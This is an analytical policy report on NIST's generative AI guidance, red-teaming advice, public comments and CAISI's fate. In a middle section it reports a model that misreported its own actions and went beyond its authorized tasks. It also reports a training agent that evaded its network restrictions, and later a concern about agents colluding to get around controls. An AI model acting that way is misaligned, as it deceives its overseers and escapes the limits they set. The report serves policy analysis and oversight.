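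Neither document sets a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. Under the misuse-risk draft, the developer judges whether a risk is within its own tolerance. After two successes in 30 attempts, the dye developer could release the chatbot without fixing the weakness and document why it considered this acceptable.

There is no deadline for fixes either. MG-2.4-003 comes closest, with a timeline for issues that trigger an incident response, but the organization chooses its length. A weakness that a red team finds before launch may never count as an incident, so the timeline may not apply to it.

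No one outside the organization verifies that it acted on the findings. Under MS-4.2-005, the organization itself verifies and documents that it incorporated the results of public feedback exercises, including red teaming, into its release decisions. Under MS-2.7-006, it measures the share of recommendations from security checks and incidents that it has implemented. This figure can mislead, because an organization that fixes nine trivial flaws and leaves one serious flaw open will report 90%.

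Employees might notice that a finding has been neglected. The Generative AI Profile suggests protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated risk to public safety (GV-2.1-005). Practice 6.3 of the misuse draft includes policies to protect and reward people who report model issues related to misuse.

NIST can reasonably defend leaving out a numerical threshold, because testing methods are immature and actual harm also depends on things outside the model, such as whether an attacker can buy the materials. In a footnote to the misuse-risk draft, NIST concedes that some of the objectives may not be fully achievable yet, and that following the practices may only bring a developer closer to them.

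A single limit on the share of attacks that succeed would also be easy to game. If NIST had set it at 5%, a company could have passed by hiring weaker testers or giving them less time. The draft concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools, so the right limit would change whenever those tools came to offer the same help. A limit chosen in January 2025 might soon have been too strict for some risks and too lax for others.

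This defense is much weaker for deadlines and outside checks. An auditor doesn't need a reliable measure of bioweapons risk to see whether a company repeated its red-team exercise after changing a filter. A fixed deadline would be awkward because some flaws require retraining, but NIST could have suggested that developers set their own deadlines and publish how often they meet them. It could also have suggested that they publish their thresholds before testing begins. The guidance would still have been voluntary.

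### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because it fell short of the company's own safety and alignment standards, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

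The press coverage gives no sign that NIST's guidance influenced the decision, but the decision looks like the kind of "no-go" described in GV-1.3-002. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users about its work. The misuse-risk draft would not have covered these failures, because they did not depend on a user who wanted to do harm. A developer could complete every step in Objective 5 and still release a model that exceeded its instructions.

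Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorized actions, since a model that keeps trying may also try things it shouldn't. A developer facing this tradeoff has to retest both persistence and safety after each change, because a fix for one may undo progress on the other.

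Mint also reports that OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, despite placing it at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The release is compatible with the draft's approach, which bases the decision on the risk left after safeguards rather than on capability alone, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

Mint also describes an incident on 20 September, involving a different OpenAI model, in which an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Outsiders can use figures like these to judge how quickly a company acts on a warning, though neither NIST document sets a time limit.

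The public knows much less about the tests behind the GPT-6.1 decision. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them. The coverage gives the risks and a rough result, but not the scores, the testers' expertise, time and access, or whether the tests included red teaming. Free Press Journal calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 had led a developer to withhold one. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard, but not how strict the standard was or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

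## What did developers and civil society ask for, and what did NIST change?

NIST drew on responses to an early request for information when it drafted the Profile. It then took comments on the Profile's draft in spring 2024 (docket NIST-2024-0001), on the first misuse-risk draft until September 2024 (NIST-2024-0002), and on the second until March 2025 (NIST-2025-0001).

### The Profile

When NIST published the draft Profile, it asked whether it should sort the twelve risks into groups and whether it could combine or condense some of the suggested actions. It seems to have condensed the actions, since the tables listing them shrank from about fifty pages in the draft to a little over thirty in the final version.

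The final Profile still has twelve risks, but NIST moved hate speech from the draft's "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" category to one for dangerous, violent or hateful content. A red team that plans its work by category would now look for hate speech alongside threats and incitement.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 members, commented on this draft. SIIA (2024) asked NIST to rely on the AI RMF's approach to identifying risks, which SIIA valued as flexible when impacts are hard to foresee. NIST organized the actions under the framework's four functions but kept its own list of risks.

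### Letters on the misuse-risk draft

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society gave feedback on the first draft of AI 800-1, according to NIST. Commenters included the privacy group EPIC (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024).

SIIA commented again in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, made suggestions on all seven objectives. Two technology policy groups, TechFreedom (2024) and the Center for Data Innovation, also commented. The Center made four short requests in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

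Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) sent the letter that deals most closely with testing, *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024). Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, concentrated on risk management. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

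| Request | Who made it | Second draft | Among the updates NIST announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge models by their marginal risk | SIIA, AI Alliance, Stanford HAI, TechFreedom | Adopted | Yes |
| Make the advice workable for open models | SIIA, AI Alliance, Center for Data Innovation | Mostly adopted | Yes |
| Advise other companies in the supply chain | SIIA, AI Alliance, Stanford HAI | Adopted, briefly | Yes |
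| Add technical guidance | SIIA | Adopted in three new appendices | Yes |
| Label immature practices "aspirational" | SIIA | Not adopted, but NIST added caveats | No |
| Specify what makes a test reproducible | Stanford HAI | Adopted for capability tests, not for red teaming | No |
| Spell out protections for outside researchers | Stanford HAI | Left almost unchanged | No |
| Align with international commitments | Schuett and colleagues, SIIA | Adopted for transparency reports | No |
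| Stop basing release decisions on risk thresholds alone | Schuett and colleagues | Partly adopted | No |
| Cover AI agents or groups of them | Schuett and colleagues, Center for Data Innovation | Not in any of the twenty practices | No |
| Write guidance on risks other than misuse | Stanford HAI, MIRI | Left to other documents | No |

The last column matters because a change that matches a request may have had another cause. NIST thanked commenters as a group and didn't say which letter led to which change. The AI Alliance later claimed that NIST had adopted "many" of its recommendations. That is plausible for its recommendations on open models and marginal risk, but SIIA and others had asked for much the same changes.

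### How NIST rewrote the advice on red teaming

None of the updates that NIST announced concerns how developers should choose or run a red team, yet NIST rewrote most of Practice 4.2.

| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of testers | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence along with expertise, diversity and incentives |
| Measure of success | Specify the goal | Specify the task and a performance metric |
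| Proxy tasks | Similar enough to allow reliable conclusions | At least as easy as the real harm, counting the effect of safeguards |
| Versions to test | Different levels of access | Different levels of access, plus the model without safeguards, with them, and in a product |
| Gaps between testers and attackers | Try to close them, and account for the rest when interpreting results | Try to close them |
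| Legal protection | Consider waiving the terms of service and indemnifying testers | Consider waiving the terms of service and legal liability |
| Period covered | State how long the results should apply | Consider what may become public |
| Record of results | Results at each level of access and a summary of the team's strategies | A high-level summary that includes the team's own interpretation |

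The second draft is better on test design. A developer following the first draft could have given its red team a goal without deciding how to measure success. The new rule on proxy tasks is also clearer because it includes the difficulty that safeguards add.

Other changes weakened the advice. The first draft told developers to state how long they expected a red-team result to hold. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in January and someone posts a new way around its filter in June. A customer reading the January result in July would know not to rely on it if the developer had said it was good for three months, but would otherwise have to guess whether it still held.

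The change in legal protection concerns lawsuits by third parties. A developer that waives liability promises not to hold the tester liable itself. If it indemnifies the tester, it also covers the cost when someone else sues, such as a company whose software the tester damaged while trying out code the model wrote.

Practice 4.2 no longer includes the advice to account for gaps between testers and attackers, but NIST kept it for capability tests and included it in the glossary's definition of a margin of safety.

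### Should red teams come from outside?

In the first draft, NIST told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of them. NIST weakened this advice considerably in the second draft by making independence one factor among several.

NIST made similar cuts in two other places. The first draft suggested consulting external experts about gaps in the threat profiles, but the second mentions only "expert opinions", which could come from employees. The second draft also no longer recommends that the people who receive information about a company's risk management be independent of the development process and able to disclose deficiencies publicly.

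Neither SIIA nor the AI Alliance asked for these cuts in its letter, and Stanford HAI asked NIST to strengthen its advice on outside evaluation. NIST gave no reason for the cuts. Another commenter may have objected, or NIST may have changed its mind unprompted.

The change is defensible because the first draft, read literally, would have kept a company's own engineers off the red team and deprived the developer of the advantages of using insiders.

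The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, commented on the second draft in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CDT accepted that developers have reasons to use their own experts, but argued that they shouldn't rely on them exclusively. It asked NIST to encourage developers to include independent experts in red teams, consult them on threat profiles and capability tests, and let independent evaluators examine models before release. It said developers could protect secrets by putting safeguards on what they shared.

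CDT asked for less than the first draft recommended, because its proposal would let a team mix insiders and outsiders. For a model that could cause serious harm, CDT's proposal seems better than the rule in either draft.

CDT also wanted NIST to say that the experts could include social scientists. Engineers can measure whether a model produces sexual images of real people, but someone who studies that abuse may know more about how people make and spread the images. A developer needs that knowledge to write a realistic threat profile and, from it, set a realistic goal for its red team.

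Stanford HAI welcomed the safe harbor for outside researchers in Practice 6.4 but thought it too vague. It wanted developers to define good-faith research, say which terms of service don't apply to it, justify any action against a researcher, and let researchers appeal. Without these details, a biologist who loses her account after asking about toxins may not know whether the safe harbor covers her or whom to ask. NIST kept the safe harbor in the second draft but added none of these details.

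### How much should developers publish?

SIIA feared that publishing the main misuse risks and how a company manages them could give attackers a "roadmap". It also warned that companies might hesitate to release models if disclosure exposed them to lawsuits. Stanford HAI wanted more detail so that outsiders could repeat a developer's tests and check the results.

Stanford HAI gave evidence that developers were disclosing too little. According to its letter, as of May 2024 only three of 14 major developers ran evaluations for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. The letter also cites a study in which changing only the format of the prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A developer that reports a low score on a dangerous task may therefore have just formatted its questions badly.

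The first draft called for a description of each capability test "in enough detail to reproduce it". Stanford HAI objected that developers could interpret this in different ways, and suggested listing the elements to report: data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings used when running the model) and evaluator models (models that grade the answers). The second draft lists the same five items in the same order. This is the clearest match between a letter and a change to the draft, though NIST didn't mention the change in its announcement.

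NIST didn't go as far as Stanford HAI wanted. In its letter, Stanford HAI also suggested releasing evaluation code and data where possible. If the full code contained trade secrets, a developer could release just the part that turns test questions into prompts. Stanford HAI also called for public reporting of overlap between test questions and training data. In the second draft, NIST still advises developers to measure that overlap but doesn't specifically recommend publishing the figure.

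Stanford HAI also wanted red teaming to be reproducible, as far as security allowed. NIST did the opposite, replacing the summary of the team's strategies with a high-level summary of results. Keeping working attacks private is sensible, but a summary can describe strategies without quoting an attack. For example, "The testers split the request into ten harmless-looking questions" would help a reviewer judge how thorough the team was, and few attackers would learn much from it.

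The second draft favors secrecy only in some places. NIST added post-release evaluations to what transparency reports should cover and suggested sharing information about threat profiles with the public, but it also allowed companies to limit the sharing of sensitive details to national security authorities. NIST left the passages of Practice 7.1 that SIIA had criticized almost unchanged.

NIST also changed the purpose of disclosure. Under Practice 7.2 of the first draft, companies would share information "to promote accountability". Under the second draft, they would share it with other developers and companies in the supply chain to advance the science of AI safety. A competitor may learn a lot from another company's red-team report but has little reason to tell the public if the testing was poor.

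CDT thought the amount of documentation mattered less than whether anyone could use it. It asked NIST to explain the purpose of each document, because a record for a company's own engineers needs a different format from one for outsiders. It also suggested that developers consult the intended readers.

### Do the guidelines treat open models fairly?

The first draft's harshest critics were advocates of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. One research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, said the draft treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought". TechFreedom titled its press release *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*. Mozilla said the draft focused on models from closed developers in large companies.

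The AI Alliance made this complaint in the most detail. Objectives 5 and 6 recommended that developers control access to a model, monitor its use, and respond to misuse. The developer of an open model can do little of this once other people have copies. The AI Alliance argued that trying to keep such control would also involve developers in the operations of independent businesses. It wanted NIST to assign responsibility for each risk to whoever could best reduce it.

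The second draft meets many of these objections. NIST made the following changes:

- Objective 3 changed from managing the risk of theft to protecting the model from unauthorized access "if necessary". The AI Alliance had pointed out that nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download.
- NIST dropped a warning that sharing the weights can severely limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. A similar warning about limited options for rolling back a release remains in an appendix.
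- The example of restricting access disappeared from the advice on responding to misuse, leaving only stronger or additional safeguards.
- Developers of open models now have a suggestion they can follow: keep a feedback channel for reports of misuse and work with the websites that host their models. The AI Alliance had proposed a feedback mechanism for problematic outputs.

Stanford HAI asked NIST to add a sentence saying that the practices shouldn't discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk. NIST didn't add it, but did state its support for both open and closed models in its announcement of the second draft.

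The critics disagreed about how to treat open and closed models fairly. The AI Alliance wanted neutral advice that didn't single out a type of model, while the Center for Data Innovation wanted guidelines tailored to each type. SIIA pointed out that openness ranges from access through a website to access to the weights, code and training data.

Neutral advice may still affect open models more, as red teaming shows. The AI Alliance agreed that open developers should red-team their models before release and fine-tune them accordingly. But under Practice 4.2, the developer considers every level of access an attacker might have. For an open model, that includes the weights, and a red team with the weights can try to train the refusals away. If it succeeds, the developer can't rely on those refusals after release, even if they worked well in a chat window. The decision then depends mainly on whether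 the model has a dangerous ability.

The AI Alliance argued that outside researchers can examine an open model for weaknesses that a closed company might hide, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also said access to weights helps safety and security. This argument is strong when a flaw does limited harm and people can install a corrected version, but much weaker when the flaw lets a model help someone build a biological weapon, since attackers can keep the old version. NIST's advice to test access through an interface before publishing the weights is a sensible compromise, although it delays the benefits of open release.

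### What should NIST compare a model with?

Many of the same commenters wanted NIST to judge models by marginal risk. They cited a July 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like NIST, is part of the Department of Commerce. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. As TechFreedom noted in its letter, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be.

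The first draft already included the idea of marginal risk, but didn't use the term. In a single recommendation under Practice 1.2, NIST told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with the other tools available. In the second draft, NIST wrote marginal risk into the document's scope and named it again in the advice on risk assessments. NIST said it had "further clarified" the idea, which seems fair.

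TechFreedom had wanted a broader approach that compared marginal risks with marginal benefits. It accused NIST of ignoring the benefits of open source altogether. The first draft did tell developers to weigh a model's potential benefits when setting risk limits, but it didn't discuss the benefits of openness. The second draft has developers consider the costs and benefits of safeguards, and allows them to revise their plans if a model's expected benefits increase.

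A comparison with existing tools is clearly right for some findings. If a red team gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a simple lock, and a library book gives the same explanation, withholding the chatbot would protect nobody. The comparison is less clearly right when the existing tools include other AI models, as they do in NIST's advice.

Suppose an amateur using ordinary tools has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, and each new generation of models adds one percentage point. Each model adds little risk compared with its predecessor, but after ten generations the chance is 11%. Withholding the tenth model would prevent only the last point of that increase, as long as attackers could still use the ninth. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to a single release, but someone also needs to track the total. A developer could do so by comparing each model with a fixed baseline,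 such as the tools people had before generative AI, as well as with its latest rivals.

NIST didn't apply the idea to its advice on red teaming. In Practice 4.2, it doesn't tell developers to give the same task to people who have only a search engine or an older model. Without that comparison, a successful attack shows that the model can help with something harmful, but not that it adds to what the attacker could already do.

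### Can developers do what NIST recommends?

SIIA and the AI Alliance both pointed out that, in the first draft, NIST described methods for measuring misuse risk and testing safeguards as immature but still recommended that developers use them. SIIA asked NIST to call a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for it. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to recommend research into safety protocols instead of expecting developers to follow "non-existent protocols".

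NIST did nearly the opposite of what SIIA had asked when it changed the definition of an objective from an "aspirational outcome" in the first draft to a "target outcome" in the second. But NIST also conceded in a new footnote that some objectives may not yet be achievable, and it added a recommendation to account for the immaturity of some measurements. Three new appendices, on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, provide some of the technical guidance SIIA had requested.

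SIIA worried about the wording because lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, which might turn a voluntary suggestion into a duty nobody could fulfill. That is a good reason to describe limitations honestly. But NIST would have been wrong to call red teaming aspirational, because developers can learn from imperfect tests, and methods are unlikely to improve if developers wait for perfect ones.

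The AI Alliance also worried about smaller companies. It complained mainly about inconsistent rules in different countries, which cost a startup proportionately more than a large company. Schuett and colleagues wanted the amount of work to depend on a developer's risks, benefits, and ability to afford the practices. Developers of the most capable models would do more, and others could follow a lighter version of the guidance.

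NIST responded with a sentence saying that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. It also left developers to decide what is proportionate to their models' risks. These two principles can conflict. A company with 15 employees may be unable to pay for 30 expert testers, but its small size doesn't reduce the harm an attacker could do with its model. If the model is dangerous, it is better for the company to limit the release or find a partner to pay for the tests than to run a weaker test.

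Schuett and colleagues also wanted NIST to clarify which models its guidance covered. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters trained by self-supervised learning, and that few if any posed serious risks. They suggested that NIST give examples of models that were probably covered, such as any trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models that probably weren't, such as those that only handle images. NIST kept the executive order's definition without adding such examples, so a cautious company might test a fairly harmless model as if it were dangerous.

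### What should happen when a model is too risky?

Under Objective 5 of the first draft, developers would increase access to a model only when they had adequately managed its misuse risk. SIIA thought this would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. Developers would set their own risk tolerance, but SIIA expected people to read the advice as a demand for zero risk.

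NIST softened Practice 5.3, which was called "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" and let developers decide to modify, delay or cancel a release. In the new version, NIST tells developers to adopt appropriate deployment strategies, and to decide whether to modify or delay a release if they can't manage the risk. NIST removed the word "canceled", although an appendix still allows for stopping development altogether.

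NIST had also advised developers to define and document a risk threshold for each threat profile. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that gave an amateur more than a 1% chance of making a particular toxin. Schuett and colleagues argued that developers shouldn't decide whether to release a model by comparing risk estimates with such thresholds. They wanted NIST to refer to thresholds more broadly, including capability thresholds, which set the level of capability at which a model needs certain safeguards. Measuring a capability is usually easier than estimating the probability of a disaster.

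The second draft follows part of this advice. In Practice 2.1, NIST now tells developers to match the capabilities they expect with the safeguards those capabilities would require. But NIST removed its recommendation to write down a threshold and did not add capability thresholds in its place. A developer that followed the new text carefully could still produce something similar by documenting its criteria for choosing safeguards, but a less careful developer could see its red team's results before deciding what counts as a bad result.

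Schuett and colleagues also recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A red-team report would be one piece of that evidence, and developers would have to explain in the argument why the result should hold for real attackers. NIST didn't adopt the term in its practices, but in the second draft it does tell developers to present evidence that their planned safeguards are adequate.

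### Requests made in the second round

In March 2025, CDT said the new draft was a marked improvement and that NIST had taken up several themes from its earlier letter. CDT asked for independent experts, useful documentation, and limits on how developers monitor users. For monitoring, it suggested methods that show the developer only anonymized, aggregated information about what people ask.

In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that pressure to validate red-teaming results could lead to more experiments of a kind that the government already classes as dual-use research of concern. For example, if a red team gets instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, the developer may want to try them in a laboratory to find out whether they work.

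The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had made this point in the first round, and it welcomed the second draft's advice to use comparable but safer tasks. But it objected that NIST's wording was too mild, since the draft says only that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use safe proxies. The center wanted NIST to recommend outright that developers not run realistic tests of making dangerous, transmissible agents. Its case is strong because, although a proxy gives less certain results, an accident with the real agent could cause the outbreak that the test was meant to prevent.

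It also asked NIST to recommend studies of how well safeguards work, and suggested adding groups to an uplift study so that some participants use a model with safeguards and others use a version with fewer or none. Suppose 10% of people complete a harmless proxy task without a model, 30% with an unprotected model and 15% with a protected one. The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points and the protected one adds five, so the safeguards remove three quarters of the help, a reduction that a red team's success rate wouldn't measure.

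The center wanted the guidelines to also cover large AI models trained on biological data. It argued that these models are the most likely source of new pathogens, and that developers of general chatbots should test whether their chatbots can help a beginner use a biological model. The second draft mentioned biological models only briefly.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a new Practice 6.6 in *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). Under it, developers would continuously track which kinds of misuse they caught, which they missed at first, and why some safeguards failed, then share what they learned. The first draft had told developers to assess their detection systems "continually", but NIST had changed this to "periodically". With a record of attacks that monitoring had missed, the next red team could try methods that real attackers had used.

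The Institute for Security and Technology also raised the issue of AI agents, as Schuett and colleagues had in the first round. It asked NIST to add agents to its list of challenges and to consider the model itself as a possible insider threat. An agent with permission to work inside a company's systems might go beyond its task or cooperate with other agents to get around controls.

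## What became of the two documents after the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

NIST's pages give no sign that the agency has withdrawn or revised either document. The Profile is still the final version of July 2024. The misuse-risk guidance is still a draft, so NIST has not publicly answered the requests that commenters made in March 2025.

| Document | Status | Latest date confirmed |
|---|---|---|
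| AI RMF 1.0, the framework behind the Profile | Current version, with a revision in progress | 24 August 2026 |
| The Profile (AI 600-1) | Final version of July 2024, no replacement listed | 19 June 2026 |
| The misuse-risk draft (AI 800-1) | Second draft of January 2025, no final version listed | 27 March 2026 |

On 27 March 2026, NIST's web page for the misuse-risk draft still said that comments were open "through March 15, 2025". Digital Policy Alert, an outside tracker of technology rules, listed no step after that deadline as of December 2025 in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. NIST could have finished or dropped the draft since March 2026, but a page left out of date for a year suggests that work had stopped.

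### The end of the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The revocation ended developers' duty to report red-team results, a duty that would have given NIST's guidance some legal weight.

The revocation didn't cancel either document. NIST had already published the Profile, and voluntary advice doesn't need an executive order to remain available. In December 2025, eleven months after the revocation, NIST still described the Profile in its publication record as written "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order". The AI RMF has a firmer basis because Congress, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, directed NIST to write it, and a president can't revoke a statute.

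The order was revoked five days after NIST released the second misuse-risk draft, removing a provision that NIST had named as the draft's legal basis. NIST still updated the draft's web page on 4 February and kept the comment period open until 15 March, so the revocation alone doesn't explain why no final version followed.

The draft's definitions of red teaming and of a dual-use foundation model both come from the revoked order. Its title page names the US AI Safety Institute as the author and Gina Raimondo, President Biden's appointee, as Secretary of Commerce. NIST could update the title page in minutes, but replacing the definitions would take longer. It could also keep them, since they are just as clear without the order.

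### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST. According to the statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast, its evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

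Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* gives a fuller list of CAISI's tasks. It would help companies develop voluntary security standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also check foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control).

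Most of the misuse-risk draft fits this mission. Its two appendices on particular subjects cover chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks, the three risks Lutnick named. NIST's focus on marginal risk should also appeal to an administration that wants to avoid unnecessary restrictions. The draft's other leading example, sexual imagery of children or of real people without their consent, fits less well, but Lutnick didn't exclude it, since his list began with "such as".

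The Profile is further from the new mission than the misuse draft is. Of its twelve risks, only weapons and information security closely match the risks Lutnick named. Harmful bias, over-reliance on chatbots and environmental damage are hard to describe as matters of national security.

The Profile was never AISI's document. The framework behind it belongs to the Information Technology Laboratory, another part of NIST, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Slides from March 2026 still showed the laboratory and CAISI as separate programs with separate aims (NIST, 2026). The renaming therefore changed the office responsible for the misuse-risk draft but had little direct effect on the Profile. The Profile faced a different threat seven weeks after the renaming.

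### What the White House asked NIST to delete

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, recommended more than 90 federal actions. One was for NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". This recommendation appeared in a section on free speech and American values, where the White House argued that developers should build AI with freedom of speech in mind and that AI bought by the government should reflect the truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

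How much NIST would have to change depends on what counts as a reference. The executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) contains none of the three terms, but it warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and harm "the environment, and the planet", and it includes fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST would have to rewrite much of the summary if discussing the three subjects counts as a reference, but could leave it alone if only the terms count.

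The White House's instruction named the framework but not the Profile, so NIST could follow it without revising the Profile. In practice, the two are hard to separate. For example, the Profile's action MS-2.11-002, on testing for bias, belongs to subcategory 2.11 of the framework's Measure function. If NIST deleted or renumbered that subcategory, the action would no longer have a place in the framework.

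The table below applies a narrow and a broad version of the instruction to the Profile's advice on red teaming. The entries are predictions, since NIST has published no revised text.

| Advice in the Profile | If NIST removes only the named terms | If NIST removes the subjects too |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix: choose red teams that are diverse in demographics and profession | Perhaps new wording | Profession and knowledge of the field remain |
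| MP-1.2-001: build teams with a range of skills, demographic groups and lived experience | Perhaps new wording | Skills and professions remain |
| MS-1.1-006: monitor whether outputs are fair to different groups | No change | Probably gone |
| MS-2.11-002: red-team for bias with special prompts | No change | Gone, or aimed at other kinds of bias |
| MS-4.2-001: try to defeat watermarks and other provenance techniques | No change | Remains, perhaps without its "information integrity" tag |
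| MS-2.7-007: attack the system's security | No change | Remains, without its "harmful bias" tag |

Removing references to climate change wouldn't affect red teaming, because none of the thirteen red-teaming actions has the environmental tag. Removing references to misinformation would make little difference. For example, a red team that strips the watermark from an AI-generated picture is testing whether people can trace the picture, which doesn't require deciding whether it is misleading. Confabulation should also stay in, since a chatbot that invents a drug dose is faulty regardless of anyone's views on free speech.

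The diversity instruction could lead to much larger cuts. Six of the thirteen actions are tagged with harmful bias, but only MS-1.1-006 and MS-2.11-002 are mainly about it, so the other eleven would probably remain even after a broad revision. Losing the advice on who should be on the team would matter more, because that advice applies to every exercise, including tests for wrong drug doses. A hospital that wanted Vietnamese-speaking testers could still cite MP-1.2-002, which gives a practical reason to recruit participants who represent the system's actual users and doesn't depend on a commitment to diversity.

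Bias testing might also continue with political slant as its subject. Counterfactual prompts that test whether a model's answer changes with a patient's gender could just as easily test whether it changes with a senator's party. The administration has its own interest in detecting slant. In its March 2026 slides, NIST quoted another recommendation from the Action Plan, to evaluate leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Counterfactual prompts would be a natural way to do that.

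Little in the misuse-risk draft is at risk of revision. Practice 4.2 lists diversity of perspectives as one of four factors in choosing a red team, and the glossary's definition of red teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. NIST could easily change both without affecting how a developer tests its safeguards against someone who wants help poisoning people.

### Has NIST revised the framework?

NIST was still working on the revision thirteen months after the White House asked for it. The March 2026 slides, prepared for NIST's outside advisory committee, list a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among future products. By 19 June, NIST's main page on the framework carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". On 24 August, NIST described a revised version as "in progress", quoted the Action Plan's instruction, and gave no publication date.

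Deleting three subjects from a document shouldn't take a year. NIST may be making larger changes, or the task may be a low priority. The original framework was slow because NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The notice doesn't mention whether the public will see a draft this time. If NIST releases one, commenters will be able to ask what happens to the Profile.

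Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the old version. On 7 April 2026, it released a concept note for another profile under the AI RMF, for operators of critical infrastructure. In June, NIST still presented the 2024 Profile on its framework page as a way to identify the risks of generative AI and choose actions against them. An organization that uses the Profile today is therefore following current NIST advice, though it would be wise to record which version it used.

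### Why the misuse-risk draft may have stalled

On the draft's page, NIST hasn't explained the delay. The best clue is that the March 2026 slides on CAISI's guidelines list three later documents in the same series (AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4) and two more on the way, but not AI 800-1. CAISI was evidently able to write guidance but chose other subjects.

CAISI's stated priorities may explain the choice. The slides list five areas of focus: spreading the use of AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Stopping criminals from misusing an American chatbot could come under secure deployment, but none of the five mentions it directly. CAISI still tested models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It may have thought running its own tests was more useful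 than advising developers on how to run theirs.

A shortage of money and staff could also have slowed the work. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The small U.S. office had to divide its experts between testing new models and finishing a long document with technical appendices on weapons and hacking.

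The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and as of November the head of NIST was running the center as acting director. This turnover may help explain why the draft was still unfinished in late 2026, but not the first year of delay, because the comment period had closed thirteen months before Burns was removed.

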